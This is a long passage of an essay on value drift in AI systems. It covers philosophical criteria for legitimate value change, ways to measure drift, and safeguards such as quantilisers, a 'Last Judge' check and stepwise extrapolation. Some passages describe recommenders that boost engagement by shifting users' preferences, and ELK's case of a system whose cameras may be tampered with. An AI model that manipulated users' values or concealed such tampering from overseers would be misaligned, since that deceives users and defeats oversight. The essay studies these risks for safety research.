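Agreement between a person's earlier and later selves can also be too weak a test. Pettigrew describes someone who values a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If he becomes a parent, he will value that life at 12 and the childless alternative at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so nudging him towards it passes the test. Yet he would end up with a life he values at 12, when he could have stayed childless and had one he valued at 120.

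### Averaging across selves

Pettigrew suggests that someone facing such a choice should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of all of them. To do this, he takes a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome. A nudge passes the revised test if this average favours it both before and after the nudge.

If the unhappy parent gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self a quarter, parenthood scores 99 (¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12) and staying childless scores 120, so the weighting rightly rules out the nudge. For the man who would love the child he adopted, Pettigrew supposes that parenthood is worth 8 now and 128 later, while staying childless is worth 12 at both times. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38, so the government may nudge him.

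This reverses the verdict that made the later-self test look wrong. The weights hardly matter either, because parenthood comes out ahead whenever the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the total. A future self who is enthusiastic enough can outweigh the present one. Suppose a man values life as a conspiracy theorist at −100, his converted self would value it at 100, and both value being left alone at 0. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter, conversion averages −50 and fails. If the converted self valued his new life at 400, it would average 25 and pass. A system could then make a change pass the test by making people value the result strongly enough.

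Pettigrew's partial defence is that a person normally has to give each of his selves some weight, but may give none to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. This exception could protect the man from his fervent successor, but it could also let the slaveholder ignore his future self if he finds abolitionist values abhorrent.

Parfit's discussion of a case from Thomas Nagel suggests a deeper objection. A young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that the man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless, because that would treat his ideals as mere tastes. Pettigrew requires him to give those future values some weight, though not equal weight, unless something defeats the obligation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that splitting someone into time-slices ignores what makes them one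 person.

A system would also have to find out what weights people use. Pettigrew gives the example of nudging someone to raise her pension contribution from £140 a month to £200. Whether she would approve depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and many people have never decided how much they do. The nudge might settle the question for her, and then her approval wouldn't be evidence that she had wanted the increase before the nudge.

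### Judging the process

If neither self is a reliable judge, a system could look at how the change came about. Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or reverse it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he hears what it is. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley's video recommendations fill up with jazz until Finley is obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, though both end up with the same taste. Finley's falls in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but commercial incentives shaped the recommendations.

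Daniel's progress fits Agnes Callard's account of aspiration. Paul's argument makes it hard to say whether choosing a transformative experience is rational, because the person's values differ before and after it. Callard replies that people can work rationally towards a value they don't yet hold. Daniel has a dim sense that jazz is worth loving, which gives him a reason to listen, and listening makes that reason clearer.

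But a dim sense can be wrong. Many people drawn to conspiracy theories begin with a feeling that the official story leaves something out, and they work hard to learn more. To them, this effort may feel just like Daniel's. Some legitimate changes also involve no aspiration. A slaveholder who had never wondered about slavery might turn against it after hearing a man describe the sale of his children.

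The process criterion is easier for an AI system to apply than the others, because the system can check what it told someone and what it left out. But each part of the criterion needs interpretation. Nobody can hear every relevant fact, and some good changes are hard to reverse. The slaveholder, for example, can't forget what he heard. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise about autonomy.

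More seriously, a faultless process can lead to a bad result. A man could decide to become a slaveholder after calm and well-informed reflection on what would make him rich.

The Russian's change also passes if Parfit's description is right. Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Most people think a person whose judgement is unclouded can release others from promises they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

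Parfit nevertheless thinks that the Russian's wife could reasonably refuse. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the middle-aged man asking her to break it is in some sense someone else. The young man calls that person "his later self" in the 1973 version and "corrupted later self" in the 1984 version, which adds a judgement about the later self's values. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thought and that his view might be much harder to live by. For one thing, even if the wife owes her loyalty to a young man who no longer exists, she still has to live with the older man who has taken his place.

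### Judging the values

Most people today would call the slaveholder's change good because slavery is wrong, without needing to know how he reached his conclusion. The better-values criterion gives the same result, and it also rules out the conspiracy theory.

But somebody has to decide which values are better. In a slave-owning society, many of the people deciding would have owned slaves. Parfit was torn about how far anyone should trust her own judgement about this. It can seem arrogant to assume that one's own values are the best, but it may be absurd to tell someone not to value more what she values more.

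The criterion also allows any means of changing someone's values. A machine that secretly rewired the slaveholder's brain would meet it if his new values were better. Ammann accepts that her own standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button respected each person's part in the change. She thinks giving up this restriction would risk much worse outcomes. Her worry applies especially to AI systems, because a powerful one with mistaken values could use the better-values criterion to justify imposing them on everyone.

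### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They point out that developers already do something like this. When raters compare answers for helpfulness or truthfulness, they are mostly judging whether an answer meets a standard, not saying what they would want as users.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a user wants. If two options seem incomparable, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It puts her values ahead of her passing requests, and it respects other people. It neither manipulates nor restricts her values, which can grow through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, choice or even drift. By drift, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to mean unplanned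 change.

This avoids some of the difficulty. An assistant could tell the would-be poet what other poets say about the life and help him try it for a month, without ever calculating which version of Derek should prevail. An assistant to the slaveholder could refuse to help him keep people enslaved whether or not his values had changed, because their claim to freedom doesn't depend on his state of mind.

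Even the Russian's case is easier to handle if he chose the system's role at the start. The trustee of an irrevocable trust normally follows its terms even if the person who set it up regrets them, whereas a secretary follows the latest instruction. If the young man had asked an AI system to act as a trustee, it could refuse his later request without deciding whether his ideals had faded legitimately.

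However, the assistant still needs a criterion for legitimate change to decide what is "normatively acceptable". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite Ammann here, say society should decide what a good assistant does, through agreement among everyone affected. In a slave-owning society, this would help only if the enslaved were included. AI systems may also influence what people expect of an assistant, and someone would then have to judge whether that change was legitimate.

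So the proposal moves the problem to an area where people have more experience. Teachers, doctors and therapists change people's values without a general theory of legitimate change, and their professions have worked out rules about consent, honesty and undue influence. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people can usually help one another acceptably without such a theory. The professional rules developed around helpers who see a limited number of people, so a chatbot that talks to millions may need stricter ones.

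### Where the criteria agree

Some ordinary changes meet all five criteria. Suppose a resident asks the town's system to teach her about wild plants because she wants to enjoy the meadows more. It tells her the truth, she can stop whenever she likes, and she is glad of the lessons both before and after. Few people would deny that she has gained something worthwhile.

Other changes fail every criterion. Suppose a betting app hides a man's losses from him and gradually makes gambling what he cares about most. He would have dreaded this beforehand, he regrets it now, and the app misled him. Hardly anyone thinks his new priorities are better.

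The conspiracy theorist is close to this second group, because only his later self judges in his favour. If someone showed him which claims were false and how his persuader had selected them, he might withdraw his approval, and the change would then count as drift by all five criteria. If he still approved, the criteria would conflict. Researchers can investigate such cases without deciding which self has authority, by asking whether the person would have agreed beforehand, whether she still approves once she knows how the change happened, whether anyone misled her, and whether she could have stopped.

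Approval alone is not enough to tell legitimate change from drift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so someone may endorse her situation at every stage because she has never had a better one. The unhappy parent also approves of his choice before and after, even though the value he places on his life falls from 128 to 12. A survey that recorded only which life he preferred would show no change.

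The cases of the slaveholder, the Russian and the poet remain in dispute, and more information wouldn't necessarily settle them. A researcher could know exactly what the Russian thought at twenty-five and at fifty, and how his views changed, and still not know whether his wife should keep her promise.

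## Measuring drift

Real people leave much patchier records than that. To find out whether its AI system has changed residents' values, a town has to rely on surveys, which contain errors, and it can't observe what the same residents would have thought without the system. It also has to examine the system itself, because drift is a change in the values acted on, and these can change while the residents' own values stay the same.

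### What the town needs to record

The town should survey residents twice before it switches the system on, asking the same people the same questions a few weeks apart. The difference between the two surveys shows how much answers vary without any influence from the system. Even answers about broad values, which are fairly steady, often correlate at only 0.6 to 0.8 between surveys, so the town needs to compare any later change with this ordinary variation before interpreting it.

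Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. To allow for this, the town could switch the system on in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and survey everyone. If support for lawns rises by 5 points where the system runs and by 3 points elsewhere, the system probably accounts for about 2 points. The estimate will be too low if residents pass on what they hear from the system to friends in other neighbourhoods. For a chatbot that a whole country uses, there may be no unaffected group for comparison.

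A fixed wording can make values look steadier than they are, so the town could write two versions of each question and assign them at random in every survey. A change that appears in both versions is less likely to come from the wording.

The town could check the system by keeping a fixed set of test cases, such as whether to clear flowers from a path, and having the system decide them every month. If its decisions change while residents' answers about the same cases don't, the system is no longer acting on the values it started with.

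### Putting a number on change

Suppose a resident rates the importance of quiet at 3, play at 4 and wildlife at 5. A year later she rates them 5, 4 and 3. Three common measures describe this change very differently:

- Euclidean distance squares the change in each rating, adds the squares and takes the square root. Here it is √(4 + 0 + 4), or about 2.8, and 0 would mean no change.
- Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the two profiles. It multiplies the matching ratings, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two profiles, which gives 46/50, or 0.92. Identical proportions would give 1.
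- Rank correlation compares only the order of her priorities. It is −1, the lowest possible value, because the order has reversed.

Cosine similarity alone would make her look almost unchanged, because even quite different profiles tend to score high on it when all the ratings are positive.

Entropy measures how evenly a population is spread across different positions. If a share p of residents holds each position, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all positions. Four park plans with equal support give 2 bits, while one plan with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each give 1.36. Entropy falls as people's positions become more alike, but it doesn't measure which positions they hold. If the 70 per cent moved together from lawns to meadows, entropy would stay the same. The result also depends on what counts as a position. In the WildChat study, variety mainly reflected which ideas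 people mentioned, not which side they took.

The rate of later endorsement is the share of people with changed values who accept the change after learning accurately how it happened. This measure relates most directly to the definition of drift, but people can come to approve of a change they would have dreaded. The town could therefore ask residents at the start which changes they would object to. If 50 residents' values change and 40 of them now approve, the endorsement rate is 80 per cent. That rate would be much less reassuring if 30 of those 40 had objected beforehand.

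### Fifty residents who move the same way

Suppose the town surveys all 1,000 residents twice, a year apart, on a scale from 0 (all meadow) to 100 (all lawn). Their true views follow a bell curve with an average of 49.5 and a standard deviation of 10, and each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5. During the year, 950 residents keep their views and 50 move 20 points towards lawns.

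The average rises slightly, from 49.5 to 50.5, but the share of residents above 50, on the lawn side of the scale, rises from 48 to 50.5 per cent, enough to reverse a vote. The shift in the average is also easy to detect, because random errors in 1,000 pairs of answers would usually move the average by less than half a point.

Finding the individuals who moved is much harder. The town might look for anyone whose answer changed by about 14 points or more, which random error alone would cause 5 per cent of the time. This test would pick out about 40 of the 50 people who moved, along with about 48 whose views had not changed. The direction of the changes gives a clue, since about 64 of these people's answers would have shifted towards lawns and 24 towards meadows. The correlation between the two surveys would fall from 0.80 to about 0.75, which few researchers would find alarming.

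If 25 of the 50 had moved towards meadows instead, the same number of people would have changed, but the average would have stayed at 49.5. If all 1,000 residents had moved one point towards lawns, the average would have risen to 50.5 without anyone changing noticeably. The town therefore needs to report how many people moved and in which direction, as well as the change in the average.

### A baseline for recommender systems

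In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before a platform deploys a new recommender, how it would shift people's preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown people and what those people chose. The network uses each person's history to estimate their current preferences and simulate how those preferences would change under a different recommender. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the team had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices.

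Ideally, the researchers would have compared the predicted preferences with those of people who could see everything on the platform and choose freely. No such people exist, so they used a recommender that picks items at random. This only roughly approximates having no system, because a random feed still influences people through what the platform stocks. In the simulation, preferences also shifted under the random recommender, but in the opposite direction from the shift under the trained recommenders.

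They measured the gap by comparing how much a person now values each item she picked with how much she would value it under the baseline preferences. If a resident values a lawn video at 9 but would have valued it at 4 under the baseline, the video adds 5 to the gap. This measure counts only items people pick from what the system offers, so it could miss that they have lost their taste for things the system no longer shows.

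The table gives the total value of the items people picked, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks engagement one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with penalties for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

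The recommender optimised for long-term engagement did best when judged by people's current preferences, but only because it had changed those preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, its recommendations were worth nothing. Penalising such shifts largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

These scores use the simulated people's true preferences, which a real platform wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues used their network's estimates instead, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored 2.05 against the random-feed baseline, although its true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised version higher overall. A platform could therefore use this method to choose between two recommenders, but might wrongly conclude that a harmful one was harmless.

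All the people were simulated, and the team set up the environment so that shifting preferences would be advantageous. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly because people's beliefs about the world change. Their model covers only what someone wants at the moment of choosing, so a platform that used it could detect a new taste in videos but not a change in long-held values.

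### Learning from nine centuries of text

Researchers cannot use a comparison group to study moral changes that take generations. If they could predict such changes from history, they could compare their predictions with what happens once people use AI systems. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this kind of prediction. They trained separate versions of the language model Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to represent the people of each period. They then gave each version a questionnaire and converted its answers into a profile of 19 numbers.

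In one test, an assistant's developers retrain it on answers from one century after another, and it has to keep up. A second test scores the assistant on how closely it resembles later centuries it hasn't been trained on. A third also trains the simulated people on what the assistant writes, so the assistant can influence them.

The best assistant scored 7.0 out of 8 for keeping up. On the prediction test, retraining on the latest century scored highest, at 31.7 out of 45, and the best method that projected past trends forward scored 31.3. Projection helped in some other set-ups, including those that used RLHF, where it raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. Some of the low scores are weak evidence of how well a model tracks values, because a model got zero if training had damaged it too badly to answer the questions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory".

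The scores are also hard to interpret because they are sums of cosine similarities between profiles of positive numbers. On basic moral questions, the models for all nine centuries had similar profiles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basics of morality have been stable throughout history, but the models may also be poor stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the historical collection. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model answered that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval believer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models captured historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts are overwhelmingly in English.

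New concepts, which Qiu and colleagues think have driven much of moral progress, would remain a problem even with good stand-ins. A trend in past answers can't predict what people will think about a question nobody has asked yet, such as whether a letter written by someone's AI assistant counts as her own view. The prediction test also counts resemblance to later centuries as progress, though later values could be worse. This doesn't matter for a baseline, which only has to predict how values would have changed.

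### A society that was wrong from the start

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) measured the values of both individuals and the population in the same simulation. Its 1,238 simulated people were based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had an assigned position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. Language models played these people in discussions of topics such as the retirement age. Each person had about six conversations and remembered earlier ones. Another model read the conversations and judged which values each person expressed.

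Under the strict standard, a person assigned to one end of a scale had to lean clearly that way. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) | Ended up traditional and survival-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
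| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 39.2% |

The team had assigned only 10.3 per cent of people to the traditional, survival-minded group. With GPT-4o, the group grew by about 8 percentage points, although under 2 per cent of individuals drifted. Unlike the fifty residents in the example above, those who drifted can't account for most of that growth, even if they all moved in the same direction. Most of the difference must already have been present in the first two conversations, because the models never properly adopted the values they were given.

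Anyone who compared only the assigned and final values would have blamed the conversations for this. A study of drift therefore has to measure the starting values rather than assume they match the intended ones. The same applies when developers tell an AI system to follow a town's wishes.

The low drift figures are also partly due to how Atif and colleagues measured it. They compared each person's first two conversations with the person's whole history, which includes those two and averages only about six conversations. This overlap makes people look more stable. The judging was also imprecise, with agreement between the judge and two human annotators on 40 conversations at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate.

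A smaller test with 82 simulated people left out details such as age, job and religion from the descriptions and kept only the assigned values. GPT-4o then expressed those values 71 per cent of the time. Real people's values don't depend on how much biography a researcher includes in a prompt, so stable values in such a simulation are weak evidence of how stable people's values would be.

### When the answers contradict each other

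Researchers have also tested how consistently language models express their own preferences. These tests matter for measuring drift because a survey method that produces contradictory answers can make values appear to change when they haven't.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they preferred, drawing from 500 possible events such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three events the team checked, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The preferences of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it also stayed much the same when the team translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long stretches of software code.

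When they had no clear preference, some models always picked the first option and others always picked the second. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, so that this pattern would count as indifference. If a drift study reversed the options between surveys, an indifferent model's preference would seem to have changed.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found problems that don't show up in simple comparisons. They took 100 of the same statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. In the town example, residents would read seven descriptions of the pond, each making it cleaner than the last, and choose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as a bandstand. A consistent resident should not choose the pond less often as it gets cleaner.

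When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the more attractive one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared each version with an unrelated statement, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step series never dipped. GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode scored 99 per cent on the direct comparisons and 41.3 per cent on the series. Consistency was lowest on personal freedom and religion, topics on which people often disagree strongly and a town might most want to detect drift.

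Most series broadly rose, but a single small dip is enough to fail this test. A test of people would have to allow for chance. If a resident's true rate of choosing the pond rose from 50 to 55 per cent between two neighbouring steps, and she answered 20 times at each, her measured rate would still fall nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues used settings that remove most randomness from the models' answers, so chance explains less of their result.

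Turning on the reasoning mode raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. If the town changed such a setting between two monthly checks, its system's values might appear to have drifted even if only its way of answering had changed.

### Testing an extrapolation

Researchers could also turn parts of spread, muddle and distance, the three quantities that Yudkowsky proposed, into measurements.

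The town's system could estimate spread by predicting a resident's view of the pond fence 100 times, varying the facts she learns and the order in which she hears the arguments. If she favours the fence in 90 of the predictions, the entropy of the results is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. High entropy is a good reason not to act on the prediction, but low entropy is less informative because all 100 predictions may share a bias. The three models in the simulated society, for example, all exaggerated the number of traditional, survival-minded people.

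Muddle is easier to test with real people. The town could ask a resident how she would feel if it fenced the pond and, separately, how she would feel if it didn't. If she would complain either way, she may be muddled, and the town should ask again a month later. If she gives the same two answers, the contradiction is probably real. If her answers change, she may have no firm view.

To measure distance, the town could explain an extrapolated wish to a resident in stages and record how much explanation she needs before she accepts it. Closing the pond might take one sentence about the water test, while replacing the lawns might take a year of ecology lessons. To check that residents aren't just being swayed by a skilful explanation, the town could give some of them an equally polished argument for a wish the system had made up, and tell them afterwards that it was invented. If they accept the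 invented wish as often as the real prediction, their agreement shows only that the system is persuasive.

The town can also check short-distance predictions. Before the town publishes the water test, the system could predict how each resident will respond, and the town could compare those predictions with the residents' answers. A medium-distance check would take longer. The town could offer ecology lessons to a random group of volunteers and see whether their views develop as the system predicted, though the result would depend partly on who volunteered and how the teacher presented the subject.

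Researchers cannot ask anyone whether a long extrapolation is correct, because no resident has spent a thousand years reflecting on parks. A resident today might not understand the conclusions of someone who had. Researchers could check whether several systems make the same prediction, but systems that learned from the same text could easily share the same mistake.

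## Preventing drift

Since nobody can check a long extrapolation directly, designers have proposed limiting what a system may do with one. Other safeguards limit how hard a system may pursue a score, or require it to consult the people it serves again. Most of these safeguards are supported by arguments and proofs rather than trials.

### Giving more weight to "don't"

Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. In his proposal, a predicted wish loses force as the distance or spread of the extrapolation increases, and a "do this" loses force much faster than a "don't do that". He gave no formula, but suppose that each further year of simulated reflection halves the force of a "do this" and cuts the force of a "don't" by a tenth. After five years, a "do this" keeps 3 per cent of its force and a "don't" keeps 59 per cent. If the town's system ignored anything below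 50 per cent, it would disregard a prediction that residents would come to want their lawns dug up, but it would act on a prediction that they would come to regret filling in the pond.

A system that mistakenly rules out one future should usually do less harm than one that mistakenly steers people into a particular future, because people can still choose among the futures that remain. When the extrapolation is too chaotic and the system stops instead of guessing, it has to stop visibly, so that people know it has failed.

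This approach needs a clear line between acting and refraining. The town mows its lawns every week, so an instruction to let the grass grow could count as acting or refraining. The approach also partly protects existing mistakes. A wish to stop keeping chimpanzees in cages would count as a "don't", but giving the chimpanzees somewhere else to live would require a "do this".

Yudkowsky soon worried that if every improvement on the programmers' first attempt needed very wide agreement, people might never fix its faults, a problem he called "inertial mud". A rule that requires compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on removing it. He decided that his caution rules might suit a society people lived in, but belonged in the starting procedure only if they didn't get in the way of replacing it.

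### A final human check

Yudkowsky also considered having someone look at the predicted outcome before the system acts on it. This "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person, would answer only yes or no. The check would guard against a system that works as designed but still harms people.

But people could mistake a good future for a fault, as the ancient Greeks might have. Yudkowsky thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and he was sure that something about any better future would horrify people alive now. A judge who rejected anything horrifying would therefore reject every good future, but if she learned to overlook her horror, she might approve a terrible one. He left open whether the check was necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until it visibly works better than you do. Here, that means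 the system must be better than its programmers at checking systems like itself.

Limiting the judge to a single yes or no makes the programmers less tempted to overrule a future they dislike. Arbital suggests that she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers no, so that the programmers learn only her answer. Looking at a simulated future could also endanger her, because it could contain material that takes over the mind of anyone who sees it.

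Repeated attempts weaken the check. Suppose one draft in ten is sound, and the judge approves every sound draft and a tenth of the flawed ones. With a single attempt, the programmers have a 10 per cent chance of running a sound system, a 9 per cent chance of running a flawed one and an 81 per cent chance of running nothing. If they keep submitting new drafts until the judge approves one, the chance that they run a flawed system rises to 47 per cent. Arbital similarly warns that if a project took a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

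Another worry is that most people's extrapolated selves might endorse something monstrous, such as owning artificial beings as slaves. For this case, Arbital describes a vote by the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors. They can accept or reject the result of extrapolating everyone, but can't amend it. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject that too, the system shuts down.

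These voters would be harder to shock than a present-day judge. But a fault in the extrapolation method would affect both them and the plan they were voting on. The procedure also gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

### Extrapolating in small steps

If an extrapolated self is very unlike the original person, its approval may mean little to her. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has worked on this problem through indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term for giving a system a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano set out what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

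He has since suggested reaching an idealised self gradually. The system starts with a slightly improved version of a person, that version approves or rejects the next small improvement, and so on. People often improve their judgement like this. Someone who is tired and upset can tell that she would decide better after a night's sleep, and the next morning she may see that she should talk to someone who knows more. She doesn't need to foresee what she will conclude. The method addresses the distance between a person and her idealised self, because nobody has to approve a self she can't understand.

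A person can approve every small change to her values and still end up with a view she would have rejected at the start. For example, on the scale from 0 (all sports pitches) to 10 (all wild meadow), a resident at 5 might trust any version of herself within 1 point of her current view. If the system moves her up half a point at a time, each version approves the next, and after ten steps she is at 10. At the start, she would not have trusted any version of herself beyond 6.

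This doesn't show that she has gone wrong. A slaveholder could become an abolitionist by similar steps, and his first self would reject the result too. If the system required the first self to approve every later step, the resident would stop at 6 and the slaveholder would probably keep his slaves.

Mistakes can also accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, 100 steps have a 63 per cent chance of introducing at least one. The best reply is that later selves should be better at finding earlier mistakes. If they undid a tenth of the outstanding mistakes at every step, the average number outstanding would never rise above 0.1. But some mistakes change what later selves count as a mistake, so those selves would have no reason to undo them. Christiano expected the simple version of his method to become less useful after a few steps, once people had fixed their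 most obvious problems. He also thought even an early step could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

### Settling for the top 1 per cent

A system can also do harm by searching too hard for a high score, even if it never extrapolates anyone's wishes. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a design that chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the best one.

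A quantiliser starts from a probability distribution that people trust, such as one over the plans a town's planners might draw up. If it is set to 1 per cent, it ranks these plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up 1 per cent of the probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

This caps expected harm. If the planners would produce plan a with probability γ(a), and the quantiliser keeps the top fraction q, it picks each plan in that fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never picks any other. Its expected harm is the sum of γ(a) × c(a)/q over the top plans, where c(a) is the harm plan a would do (zero or more). That can't be more than the same sum over all plans, which is 1/q times the planners' own expected harm. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the planners'.

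If the planners' plans do £50 of damage on average, the quantiliser's do at most £5,000 on average, and that much only if all the harm comes from plans in the top 1 per cent. If one plan in a million would poison the water supply, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices on average. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan would choose the poisonous one whenever that plan scored best.

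The cap holds no matter how inaccurate the plans' scores are, whereas the results on heavy-tailed errors depend on how those errors are distributed. Best-of-100 sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied, has the same cap, because a plan can be chosen only if it appears among the 100 draws.

A quantiliser gives up some value. In the example where value and error both follow a standard bell curve, picking the best-scoring of 1,000 plans gave residents an average value of 2.3, while sampling from the top 1 per cent gives them 1.9. If the errors follow the Cauchy distribution instead, sampling gives them only about 0.03, so the quantiliser limits the harm but provides almost none of the benefit.

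The guarantee also depends on how the town uses the system. If the system quantilises two decisions separately, a harmful pair of choices can become 10,000 times as likely as it would be if the planners chose, so the town should have the system choose whole plans. Even then, a hundred times a small risk may still be too much if the harm is catastrophic. The proof also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out, which may not hold for a system that runs the parks of five hundred towns.

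A quantiliser can only choose what its trusted distribution contains. If the planners have never thought about wheelchair users, even the best 1 per cent of their plans will probably have steps that block wheelchairs. The design prevents strange new errors by staying close to what people already do, so it also tends to repeat their existing mistakes.

### Asking when readings disagree

When the tai chi class asked to use the lawn, the town's system couldn't tell whether residents disliked noise or crowds, but it could ask them. A system that keeps several interpretations of a value, and consults people whenever those interpretations would lead to different decisions, should be less likely to extend that value too far.

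*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, recommends something similar for a different problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond, and its owners want to know whether the diamond is there or whether someone has tampered with the cameras. They train several "reporters", components that answer questions about what the system knows, and treat an action as suspect if even one reports tampering. A faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a human would give from the camera pictures, so if one reporter raises an alarm a human would not have raised, it is probably worth heeding even when all the others disagree. This reasoning fails if developers train reporters to raise alarms or simply to disagree with each other.

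This kind of caution produces many questions. Suppose the town's system keeps ten readings, and each flags 2 per cent of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of harmless requests will be flagged by at least one reading. But if each reading detects half of the real problems, all ten together will miss only about one in a thousand.

But readings learned from the same survey tend to miss the same things. *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore recommends using data from different people, who may make different mistakes, along with a small amount of data prepared with extreme care. Even with these precautions, it says the methods will probably break down in large models that have learned to carry out their own searches.

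The answers may not be stable either, since a resident who has never thought about silent crowds may form her view while answering. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could explain the contradiction and ask again. If the new answer depends heavily on how the contradiction is explained, the helper could let the person choose from all three at once. The town could similarly let the tai chi class use the lawn for a month and see whether anybody minds.

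### Floors that no preference can override

People can also give a clear and stable answer that a system shouldn't act on. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI needs a fixed floor that people's preferences can't override. The system should aim for competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help without breaking one of these constraints, it should refuse. Within these limits, they want AI to adapt to differences such as those between individualists and collectivists, which leaves room for methods that keep each group's values separate.

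The floor mainly addresses drift that comes from pleasing people. Users say they want accurate answers, but often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Rewarding good outcomes instead would also encourage dishonesty, because patients may be more likely to keep taking a treatment if someone exaggerates its benefits. If honesty were one consideration among many, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the system to be honest however much good a lie would do.

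They accept some compromises in practice. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires it to omit something, as the European right to be forgotten does, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission if it legally can. If a law requires it to say something false, it should decline to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids silence, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

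Critics say that such a floor is itself a set of contested values, a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part, unlike opinions about gender roles, can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly officials apply the rules.

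This reply shows that people can measure the standards, but not that they have chosen the right ones, since a system could also measure how often children obey their parents. Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. That is persuasive for accuracy and competence, because a system can hardly work out what people want without them. They concede that the case for honesty and lawfulness is less certain, because an idealised humanity might approve of some lies told out of kindness. They would forbid those lies anyway, so that part of the floor is a value judgement like those it overrules.

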